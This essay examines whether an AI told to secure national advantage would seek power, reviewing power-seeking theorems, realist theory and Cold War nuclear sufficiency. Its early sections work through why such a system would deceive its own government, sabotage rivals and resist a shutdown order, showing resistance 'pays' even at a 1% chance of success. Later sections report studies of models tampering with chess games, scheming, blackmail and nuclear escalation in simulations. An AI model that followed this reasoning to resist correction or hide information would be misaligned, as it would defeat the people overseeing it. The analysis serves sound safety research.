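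Thorstad, a critic of the argument, accepts that it is fairly easy to show that certain means would be useful to an AI. He thinks it is harder to show that the AI would pursue them, and harder still to show that it would do so to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

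### What follows from a goal of national advantage

National advantage differs from most goals in three ways. It is relative, because it depends on the rival's position. It must be lasting, because a lead matters little if it soon disappears. And it is contested, because the rival is trying to take it away. We can see what follows by imagining a system whose only goal is its country's lead, x − y in the notation used earlier.

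An AI system told to secure national advantage would seek more chips, electricity and researchers, because each would add to that advantage. A system looking for a cancer cure could in principle have enough computing power, but this one would need more whenever a rival country built another data centre.

The mandate would also lead the system to favor secrecy. In the earlier example, the rival gained 6 points for every 10 the leader gained, so the lead grew by 4. If secrecy cut the rival's gain to 2, the lead would grow by 8. Officials could leak information when they testify in public or share findings with allies, so the system would have a reason to tell its own government less.

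Setting the rival back also widens the lead, so the system would choose sabotage whenever that was easier than widening the lead by the same amount through its own progress. A goal of pure advantage gives the system no reason to avoid violence, though it does not always favour violence, because an arms control agreement might secure a greater advantage.

Self-preservation follows less directly from the mandate. The system has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects the country's lead to shrink without it. But if engineers want to replace it with a better system that has the same goal, it should favor the replacement.

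The system comes into conflict with its own government when the government changes course. In the earlier example, the country is at 100 and the rival is at 80 and gaining 10 points a year. Suppose a new president orders the project to stop. If the system complies, the lead over the next three years will be 10, 0 and −10, for a total of 0. If it keeps the project going at the rival's pace, the lead will stay at 20 each year, for a total of 60. If resistance has a probability p of succeeding, and failure leaves the same lead as compliance, resisting adds 60p to the expected total. By this measure, even a 1% chance of success makes resisting the better choice.

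Developers could also train the system to place a value c on obedience. It then complies whenever c is more than 60p. If resistance has a 50% chance of working, c must be above 30. But if the system looks ten years ahead instead of three, the difference between the two paths grows from 60 to 550, and c must be above 275. A fixed preference for obedience that is strong enough for a short task may therefore be far too weak for a lasting one. A system that never weighed obedience against the lead would be safer.

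How the system responds to an order to stop depends largely on how it understands its assignment. If its goal is to do what the elected government currently wants, the order changes its task, but if its goal is to keep the country's lead, the order is an obstacle. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, but a system committed to a country's power might not obey that country's next government.

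Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argued more broadly in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2019) that a self-improving system with almost any goal would build up military power if it had potential rivals, either to fight them or to bargain with them. Even a benevolent system might do so. They expected this tendency to merge with national defence, where people would already be asking for weapons. People would then find it hard to recognise an AI system's pursuit of military power as a fault, because the system would seem to be doing its job well.

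The system's own government could become one of those rivals. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI system will get the upper hand and the system expects them to shut it down. Each side might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the convergence thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal under most ways of assigning the rewards.

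In a small decision tree, for example, a system first chooses whether to shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets it choose between two others, A and B. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in an unknown order.

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
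| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

If an AI system can either be shut down or stay on and reach one of two other outcomes, staying on is best in four of the six possible rankings of those three outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) works through the same numbers with Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The paper also proves that the tendency grows with the number of options. If one path leads to 500 times as many outcomes as another, it is the better path for at least 500 times as many reward functions as the other path is.

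Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the reward an agent could expect on average if it acted optimally:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

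These proofs apply to optimal agents in finite worlds, but real systems are not optimal and operate in more complex environments. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and found the same tendency in agents that settle for a good enough outcome, agents that choose at random, and even agents that try to get the least reward possible.

That breadth is also a reason for caution. Averaged over the six rows of the table, all of these agents stay on two times in three because two of the three outcomes require it. The result comes from counting outcomes, so we can infer little from it about what any particular agent wants.

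Thorstad makes a similar complaint. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, most reward functions would make it optimal to go there, and designers could solve the shutdown problem by building one. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

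He also objects that developers do not assign rewards at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could write down the opposite values, but it isn't just luck that he holds these. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

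The theorems are useful when an agent's goal is unknown. They are largely irrelevant to a system ordered to keep its country ahead, because that goal is known and one can ask directly whether shutdown would serve it.

### Does the argument survive its critics?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied the case in which an agent's desires really are random. He found that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or keep their options open. But Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that taking power from humanity might not keep an agent's options open, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. When critics pressed him about plans that involve seeking power, Gallow replied that an agent is somewhat drawn to such plans because there are more of them, and somewhat put off because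 they are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

This is a serious problem for the claim that almost any superintelligence would seek power. According to Thorstad, it means that nobody can show that an agent would seek power dangerously without assuming something more specific about what the agent wants. But a national mandate could supply those assumptions. A system that wants its country to stay ahead does not have random desires, and its goal is nearly the same as power over rivals.

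Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a different objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. On their view, an agent should take the means to its current goals, but it has no reason to pursue a goal it has dropped. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, as people roughly do. A goal of lasting advantage makes this more likely, because it explicitly covers later years. A system that cares now about the country's lead in 2040 has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal in 2030.

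*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the more basic question of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. An action might make success more probable or fit the goal in some other way, and the paper casts doubt on whether either account supports the dangerous conclusion. This matters less in a contest over chips and weapons, where it is usually clear which side gains from an action.

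Thorstad's point about competing values is harder to answer. The derivation above assumed a system whose only goal is the lead, but developers also train models to be honest and avoid harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours in order to find a cancer cure quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with that goal, and it refused on moral grounds. He considers this evidence that language models understand instructions too well to follow them so literally.

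A good answer in conversation is some evidence, but a model can give one and still behave badly when it has tools and a goal. The model that blackmailed a fictional employee to protect American interests also recognised that there was an ethical question. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought nobody could be very sure either that misaligned, power-seeking AI was a major threat to humanity's future or that it was no threat. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that a system single-mindedly devoted to national advantage would have reasons to seek power. Whether a national project would produce such a system is uncertain.

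### Why a threshold helps, and why it may not be enough

A threshold goal removes the most obvious reason for endless growth. Once the system has reached the set level, it loses nothing if the government halts it, so it has no reason to resist.

The system can never be entirely sure it has reached the threshold. Its tests might be wrong, or someone might have tampered with its records. A system that maximises the probability of success can always gain a little by checking again. Suppose it starts with a 10% doubt and each check halves it. After ten checks the doubt is about 0.01%, and an eleventh would still reduce it. The system could use more and more computing power to confirm something it finished long ago, and it would have a reason to stop people from interrupting.

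One answer is to penalize effort. If each check reduces the value the system gets by 0.1 percentage points, it stops after six, because the seventh would remove less than 0.08 points of doubt. But this works only if the penalty covers the right effects. If it covers electricity use but not damage to other people, the system might take over somebody else's computers because doing so carries little penalty.

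Another answer is to have the system satisfice, which means accepting any outcome that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli tested this rule on the six assignments in the table, using an agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. In two cases shutdown is worth 0, so the agent stays on. In the other four, shutdown and one other outcome both qualify, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. It doesn't prefer shutdown in any of the six. Satisficing removes the pressure to find the best outcome, but it doesn't rule out drastic plans that are good enough.

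A threshold also gives much less protection if the goal is relative. A system ordered to hold a twelve-month lead may be 90% confident that it has one. Most of the remaining doubt could concern a secret foreign project, and the system could reduce that doubt by spying on the rival or sabotaging its laboratories. Even if the rival has stopped, the system may not believe it.

It would be safer to let someone other than the system decide when the task is complete. If the goal is met once an independent panel signs a certificate, the system no longer has to remove every doubt about the world. But it might then have a reason to influence the panel, so it would also need firm limits on what it may do to get the signature.

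### Models told to win

Experiments with language models can test parts of this argument. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win against a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried to in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally tried only after a hint that normal play would not work.

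The chess engine was much stronger than the models, so they had almost no chance of winning fairly. A goal of outdoing a rival can put a system in this position whenever the rival is stronger. An important limit of the experiment is that the instruction to win did not clearly rule out tampering, so a model could have taken it as permission to tamper.

Other researchers have had models play the leaders of states. In one of the best-known studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight fictional countries interact over 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight. They tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These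 models are now very old, and the most violent had not had the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm.

The problem persisted in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear crises against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. The models tried to deceive their opponents about their intentions, and none chose to give in, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

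Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive when one approached. So an end date is not enough to make a mandate safe. If a system knows that only its final position counts, it has a reason to gamble just before the deadline.

How models behave in a simulated war is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real one. They may have played ruthless leaders because the game seemed to call for it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) raises this problem for role-play tests in general, since it is hard to tell a model's own tendencies from its compliance with a fictional persona. But a military that asked a model to advise a president in a crisis would be giving it much the same role.

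### What makes agents scheme?

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developers or users want. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Mia Hopman and colleagues studied it in realistic scenarios that gave agents the chance to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, scheming was rare under realistic conditions but highly sensitive to lines in the prompt that encouraged the agent to show more agency.

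A larger study also found that the goal mattered a great deal. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 workplace scenarios, each with an ordinary task that an agent could complete honestly. The four models they compared schemed in 22% to 32% of runs with no added goal or pressure, and in 74% to 81% when given an explicit long-term goal. Pressure alone, such as a threat of replacement, raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

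Those percentages don't estimate how often agents scheme in real use, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. Human reviewers also disagreed with about one in six of the cases that the automated judge flagged, and the models, which included o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old. Most importantly, the agents were given long-term goals such as self-preservation and influence. The study shows that agents will often pursue such goals when told to, but not that a different goal, such as national advantage, would lead agents to pursue them.

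Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closer to testing that step. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a forbidden shortcut, and varied the conditions in eight ways. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate, but blocking the approved procedure raised it from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. In most cases that the researchers could confirm from the records, the model tried the approved procedure first. This fits the chess results, where the models had little chance of winning by the rules. It also suggests that grand language about national survival may be less dangerous than a target the system cannot reach honestly.

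In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the approved procedure was blocked again, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. An order to win usually doesn't include such an option, because admitting that the task is impossible counts as losing.

### Is the instruction or the training to blame?

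A system may misbehave because of its instructions or because of a goal it acquired in training, and these causes call for different remedies. In some well-known experiments, models interfered with attempts to shut them down while they were solving maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that a follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions, which directed the models to finish the problems without making clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

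Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If the same model behaves well after a change in wording, the wording was at least part of the cause. If new training changes the behaviour while the wording stays the same, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, training was also part of the cause. The 22% to 32% of runs in which models schemed without an added goal are harder to explain. The models may have learned a tendency to scheme in training, or they may have picked up cues from the scenarios, which the researchers had selected because they provoked scheming.

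Observing behaviour can't fully settle the question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used a test that scores models' answers for reasoning associated with evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and similar acts. It cautions that a high score does not establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. To find out, researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings.

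If bad behaviour comes from the instruction, a project can rewrite it, add a limit and test whether the behaviour improves. A goal learned in training is more dangerous because the system could pursue it during every assignment, including a bounded one. A system that had learned to value its country's dominance might finish a limited task, report it complete and still look for ways to extend the country's lead.

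## Can a state's wish for security ever be satisfied?

A limited mandate would not last long if the government behind it could never feel safe enough. Structural realists have argued for decades about whether a state can ever feel that safe. They explain international politics by anarchy, which Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 revision guide* defines as the absence of a central authority that can make states follow rules. A state under attack has no such authority to turn to, so it needs power of its own.

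Realists disagree about how much power states seek. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), describes defensive realists as "satisficers" and offensive realists as "maximizers". Defensive realists think states seek power until they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists think states will, given the chance, continue until they dominate their surroundings.

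### Defensive realism

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care first about keeping their position, and only then about improving it. Gowan explains in *A Calculus of Power* that Waltz thought a state that tried to dominate the others would provoke a coalition against itself. Great powers expect this, so they tend to accept the existing balance and defend it.

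States that want only security can still frighten each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) wrote that many of the steps a state takes to become safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks he was half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed Germany already was.

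The search for security can also grow in small steps. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. Jervis also quotes a 1903 memo in which the British army considered whether to build a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. The army reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have wasted money but otherwise be no worse off, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

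How much security a government wants depends partly on what it thinks would happen if a rival got ahead. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the US could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". People who disagree about a race to superintelligence often disagree about whether a country could survive a rival's temporary lead.

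In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser argued that a state that wants only security should sometimes choose restraint out of self-interest. If it arms, it may lose the race. Even if it keeps up, it may make its rival insecure enough to become more dangerous. Restraint can also show that the state isn't greedy, which speeches can't prove. But Glaser did not think restraint was always safer, since a rival that wants to expand may take advantage of it.

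### Jervis's four cases

Jervis used two variables to work out when states can be safe together. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. This affects how an arms race develops. Suppose one country spends an extra $100 million on its forces, and each side can offset every new dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents. The responses are $50 million, $25 million, $12.5 million and so on, and the total, including the first $100 million, never exceeds $200 million. If each side needs $1.20 to offset a dollar, the responses are $120 million, $144 million, about $173 million and so on, and they keep growing.

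The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and the forces an aggressor builds reveal its intentions. Together the two variables produce four cases.

| Advantage | Can others tell offence from defence? | Result | Jervis's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | "Doubly dangerous" | Europe before 1914, roughly |
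| Defence | No | A milder security dilemma | Most periods in history |
| Offence | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Missile submarines that an enemy could easily find |
| Defence | Yes | "Doubly stable" | Europe before 1914, if leaders had understood their weapons |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders wrongly believed that military technology favoured the attacker. Such a mistake can be as dangerous as technology that really does favour attack. The leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they formed alliances early, armed heavily and hurried to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

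### Where would superintelligence fit?

Aschenbrenner's assumptions put superintelligence in the doubly dangerous case. He expects a short lead to be decisive and AI to find hidden submarines and shoot down missiles, which would give offence a huge advantage. Offence would also be hard to tell from defence, because the same system could patch a country's own software and break into a rival's.

Missile interceptors that protect cities also have an offensive use, because two nuclear powers deter each other by being able to destroy each other's cities. Jervis points out that a state which could protect its own population would be free to change the status quo by force. China would therefore have good reason to see a perfect American missile shield as a threat, even if the Americans who built it only wanted to be safe.

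According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, defence keeps its advantage. States would still have trouble judging each other's intentions, but they would have time to respond, and falling behind for a year would not be fatal.

Katzke and Futerman describe something closer to the case where offence has the advantage but other states can detect preparations for it. They think a project to build superintelligence would be "highly distinguishable" from civilian AI. That isn't quite Jervis's test, since detecting a project doesn't reveal what its owner will do with it. But if every government regarded the project itself as an offensive step, a country that wanted only security could show this by not starting one, and it would get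 some warning if a rival did. Jervis adds that when offence has a large enough advantage, even a state that doesn't want to expand may prefer to move first.

The doubly stable case would require AI that clearly helps defenders more than attackers. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers recommend developing such systems, but that nobody yet knows whether or how developers could shift the balance toward defenders.

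Governments may have to choose without knowing which case they are in. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, and that a country may not know that a rival has hacked its systems. As in 1914, leaders who overestimate the attacker's advantage could create the doubly dangerous case by acting on that belief.

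Defensive realism does not always recommend restraint. Katzke and Futerman base their reconstruction of the case for racing on defensive realism because supporters of racing say that America must race to survive, not to expand. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, similarly attributes competition between states to their need to protect themselves rather than a desire for dominance, but warns that they may still race in destabilising bids for dominance.

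### Offensive realism

Mearsheimer thinks this is the normal condition of great powers. His argument has five assumptions, which Defense.info's *Realism in an Age of Uncertainty* summarises:

- Great powers operate in anarchy.
- They have some ability to attack each other.
- They can never be certain of each other's future intentions.
- Survival is their main goal.
- They act rationally.

None of these assumptions makes any state hostile, but each great power knows that another could attack it, might one day want to, and would face no higher authority if it did. A state that puts survival first therefore wants to be stronger than its possible enemies. It can't know how strong they will be in 20 years, so it can't know how much power will be enough, and it takes more whenever it can do so without giving up too much. The safest position is hegemony, in which no other state in the system can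 seriously threaten it. Mearsheimer wrote that only a "misguided state" would pass up the chance of hegemony because it thought it already had enough power.

Mearsheimer does not expect constant aggression, since most states are too weak to bid for hegemony and could lose what they have by trying. He expects great powers to dominate their own region and not the world, because oceans make it very hard to land and supply large armies. The US has done this in the Americas, and in his view no other modern state has succeeded. But a regional hegemon still has to worry that another power will dominate a different region and then build a navy to challenge it, so only a global hegemon could stop competing.

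Mearsheimer also rejects one of Jervis's two variables. According to The National Interest, he thinks military technology rarely favours defence or attack enough to change how states behave, because an army that can defend can usually also attack. He still argues that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete", in a 2026 article, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, quoted in an India's World piece of the same title.

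### Could AI make a global hegemon possible?

Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 book chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies offensive realism to AI. It contrasts the many calls for AI that benefits all of humanity with the strong likelihood that people will use AI for war. One of those calls is Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", which would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of everyone and in the service of widely shared ideals. An offensive realist would doubt that a great power could safely follow this principle, because doing so would mean sharing its greatest source of power with states that might later attack it.

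Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. Mearsheimer thinks states stop at regional hegemony mainly because they can't conquer across oceans, but a superintelligence might disable a rival's weapons and government without landing an army. Global hegemony would then be a practical aim for the first time, and on his premises a great power should want it.

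Hegemony would also give "winning" an end point, but every other great power would have the same reason to achieve it first. Rendall and colleagues add that the superintelligence might end up at the top of the hierarchy if people lost control of it.

### Does Mearsheimer's conclusion follow?

As E-International Relations observes, Waltz and Mearsheimer start from the same assumptions but reach very different conclusions. Anarchy and uncertainty alone therefore can't settle whether a state's wish for security can be satisfied. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism*, objects to three of the five assumptions: uncertainty, the primacy of survival and rationality. He argues that they are either too weak to support the conclusion or too strong to be believable. For example, Mearsheimer's argument seems to require that survival outweigh everything else a state wants, but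 governments accept small risks to their survival in order to spend money on hospitals and pensions.

Even a state that cared only about survival might not seek hegemony. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 95% chance of surviving if it stays as it is, a 99% chance if it becomes a hegemon, and a 60% chance if it tries and fails. A bid then improves its chances only if the probability of success is at least about 90%. If staying as it is gives only a 70% chance of survival, the bid needs only about a 26% probability of success. Mearsheimer's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous it is for a state to stay as it is and how likely a bid is to work, and neither follows from his five assumptions.

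The same two numbers matter in the argument about AI, where the chance of success includes the chance of keeping control of the system.

### What the historical record shows

Mearsheimer's main evidence is that Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were all much stronger than their neighbours when they began to expand. Their governments had little else in common, which suggests that their power mattered more than their leaders' personalities. He also finds that threatened states often wait for another state to fight, so an expanding power can defeat several of them before a coalition forms.

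Defensive realists can answer that all four bids failed. The National Interest scores them "0 for 4" and notes that it took more than two decades and six coalitions to bring down Napoleon. Balancing punishes expansion, but it can be slow. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide a contest over superintelligence, a coalition that took two years to form would be too late.

Some powerful states have also held back from expanding. Britain withdrew its armies from continental Europe after defeating Napoleon and again after the First World War. The US withdrew its forces after the First World War and nearly did so after the Second, and it never conquered all of Canada or Mexico. Mearsheimer attributes much of this restraint to the oceans, but Japan was also an island power, and it tried to conquer a large part of mainland Asia. The National Interest attributes the difference to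 opportunity, because no great power in Northeast Asia could stop Japan.

Its reviewer falls between the two camps, holding that states sometimes become secure enough to "temper, though not terminate" their pursuit of more power. That fits the record better than the view that states can be fully satisfied or the view that they always want more. Even Mearsheimer accepts that states are very unlikely to try to conquer a rival with secure nuclear forces. The argument about superintelligence therefore depends largely on whether those forces would stay secure.

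### Are states like maximising AI systems?

Offensive realism closely resembles the thesis of instrumental convergence, because in both an agent seeks power whatever else it wants. Rendall and colleagues note the resemblance. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) quotes Mearsheimer as writing that "realism merely requires anarchy" and that the actors could just as well be cults or gangs as states. One might add AI systems to his list.

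The pressure on a state to arm comes from other states. If a world government could guarantee its safety, a state that wanted only to survive could disarm. But an AI system that maximised its country's capability would keep seeking more chips even if the country had no rivals.

A state is also made up of people who disagree, and Slenzok criticises realists for treating it as a single actor. Voters may prefer lower taxes to another weapons programme, and Jervis expects the security dilemma to be weaker when spending on arms would take money from pressing needs at home. A single-minded AI system would have no competing interests unless its developers gave it some.

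States are hard to destroy. Jervis thinks this is one reason international life isn't worse, because a country that can survive a mistake can wait and see. An AI system that one operator can switch off is much more vulnerable, so if its goals include staying on, it has more reason than a state to act early. However, its developers can change those goals before anyone uses it, which no one can do with a great power.

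The history of great powers is therefore poor evidence about how an AI system would behave, but much better evidence about whether a government would keep a limit on its project.

### What the dispute means for a mandate

If defensive realists are right and defence has the advantage, a limited mandate could satisfy a state, even one that never takes the lead. Suppose 3 points of progress in defensive AI offset 10 points of a rival's progress in offensive AI. A project could then fall further behind in overall capability every year and still keep the country safe, although its target would have to rise as the rival advanced.

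If offensive realists are right, any limit is provisional. Congress could forbid a project to seek dominance, and the law might hold for years while dominance looked impossible or not worth pursuing. Once superintelligence seemed to put dominance within reach, legislators would have a strong reason to repeal the law, so the limit would fail when it mattered most. A rival would expect this. Jervis notes that even leaders who sincerely accept the status quo can't bind their successors.

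Still, Mearsheimer's theory doesn't make this outcome certain. Times Higher Education's *Losers locked in an endless game* (2002) noted that he uses it both to describe what states do and to advise them on what they should do. States would not need the advice if they had no choice. Britain and the US have sometimes declined to take more power, and a legislature can try to make that easier by how it defines the task.

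Whether a state's wish for security can be satisfied depends mostly on how it defines security. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who said in 1930 that security included not only protection of the homeland but also the world's respect and everything that made up the nation's "grandeur". Two countries that define security this way will almost certainly clash. The American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance has the same problem, because the US and China can't both have it. By contrast, both could protect their nuclear forces and power grids from AI-assisted attack.

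## Did Cold War planners find a point at which they had enough?

Planners defined such a point several times, but the United States built well past it each time. In nuclear strategy, sufficiency means having enough forces for a set purpose, while superiority means having more or better forces than the rival. The Navy described a sufficient force in the late 1950s, civilian leaders at the Pentagon defined one in the 1960s, and President Nixon made sufficiency official policy in 1969. Nuclear weapons seem to suit a limited goal better than most arms, since a country needs only a limited number of bombs to destroy another.

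### The Navy's finite deterrent

Around 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, thought about 40 submarines were enough to deter a Soviet attack. Each would carry 16 Polaris missiles and hide at sea, where a surprise attack could not destroy it. *A Moment in Cold War History* (Burr 2009) publishes the papers in which Burke and his staff argued for this "finite deterrent". Navy analysts had estimated in 1957 that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. Burke and his staff wanted to be certain of delivering a few weapons, which would give the president time to think and give neither side a reason to strike first. The targets would include major cities, so carrying out the plan would kill huge numbers of civilians, though Burke believed the Air Force's plans would kill many more.

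In early 1960 Maurice Stans, the budget director, learned that Polaris could hit 232 targets, enough to destroy "all of Russia". When he asked why the country then needed bombers, overseas bases and other missiles, he was told that this was "someone else's problem".

The Air Force preferred counterforce, which means aiming mainly at the enemy's weapons and bases. One of its generals, David Burchinal, argued that a force fit only for retaliation would invite Soviet aggression against America's allies. This objection was serious because a president who would surely answer an attack on New York might not risk the city to save West Berlin.

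But counterforce has no natural end point. If the Soviet Union built 100 more missile sites, the Air Force would have 100 more targets, while the Navy's list of cities would stay the same. The Air Force also gained control of targeting in 1960, when the general who commanded its bombers became director of the staff that chose targets for all the services. That staff's first war plan, SIOP-62, aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets.

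Planners also needed more weapons because they wanted near-certainty of destroying each target. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence that they sought up to a 97% assurance of destroying the first 200 targets. If one weapon has a 75% chance of destroying a target, two have a 94% chance and three have a 98% chance. Raising the standard from 75% to 97% therefore triples the number of weapons needed for the same targets.

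In September 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, rejected finite deterrence. He wanted to be able to destroy the forces that the Soviet Union might hold back for later attacks, and he doubted that the Navy's plan would protect allies. He still supported 41 Polaris submarines, almost exactly the number that Burke considered enough, but they became one part of a much larger force.

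### Assured destruction

McNamara and his advisers then developed their own test for the size of the force. The test, "assured destruction", was whether the US could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. In December 1963 the budget director, Gordon, cited a version that required destroying 150 cities, 30% of the population and 50% of industry (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*). He used it to question whether the country needed more than the 950 Minuteman missiles already in the budget. A year later McNamara's figures were 25% of the population and over two-thirds of industry.

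Two of McNamara's analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, explained the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The first two rows below give their estimates for one-megaton warheads that reach their targets, as summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The last row comes from McNamara's 1964 memorandum.

| Weapons delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
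|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | Nearly 30% | Almost 75% |

The second hundred weapons add 13 percentage points of industrial damage, and the next two hundred add about three. Enthoven and Smith concluded that returns relative to cost diminished sharply beyond 200 weapons.

A curve like this can show that extra weapons achieve less and less, but someone still has to choose where to stop. On these estimates, 200 weapons meet a standard of destroying 20% of the population, while 400 just miss a standard of 30%. Enthoven and Smith called the choice a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president and Congress accepted. The estimates also varied. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population but only half of industry.

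The strategist Keith Payne later objected, in a 2012 paper at Brookings, that such calculations make the question seem more precise than it is. They measure damage, but deterrence depends on what particular leaders fear. Still, a rough limit can be useful. An article on History News Network defended assured destruction on the grounds that "at least it was a ceiling".

Assured destruction served as a limit on forces mainly for the civilians who reviewed budgets. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, did not think the armed forces had ever adopted mutual assured destruction as their doctrine (Air and Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*). McNamara considered American forces "far more than adequate" for assured destruction, even after a Soviet first strike (the Defense Department's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*), but the country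 went on adding weapons.

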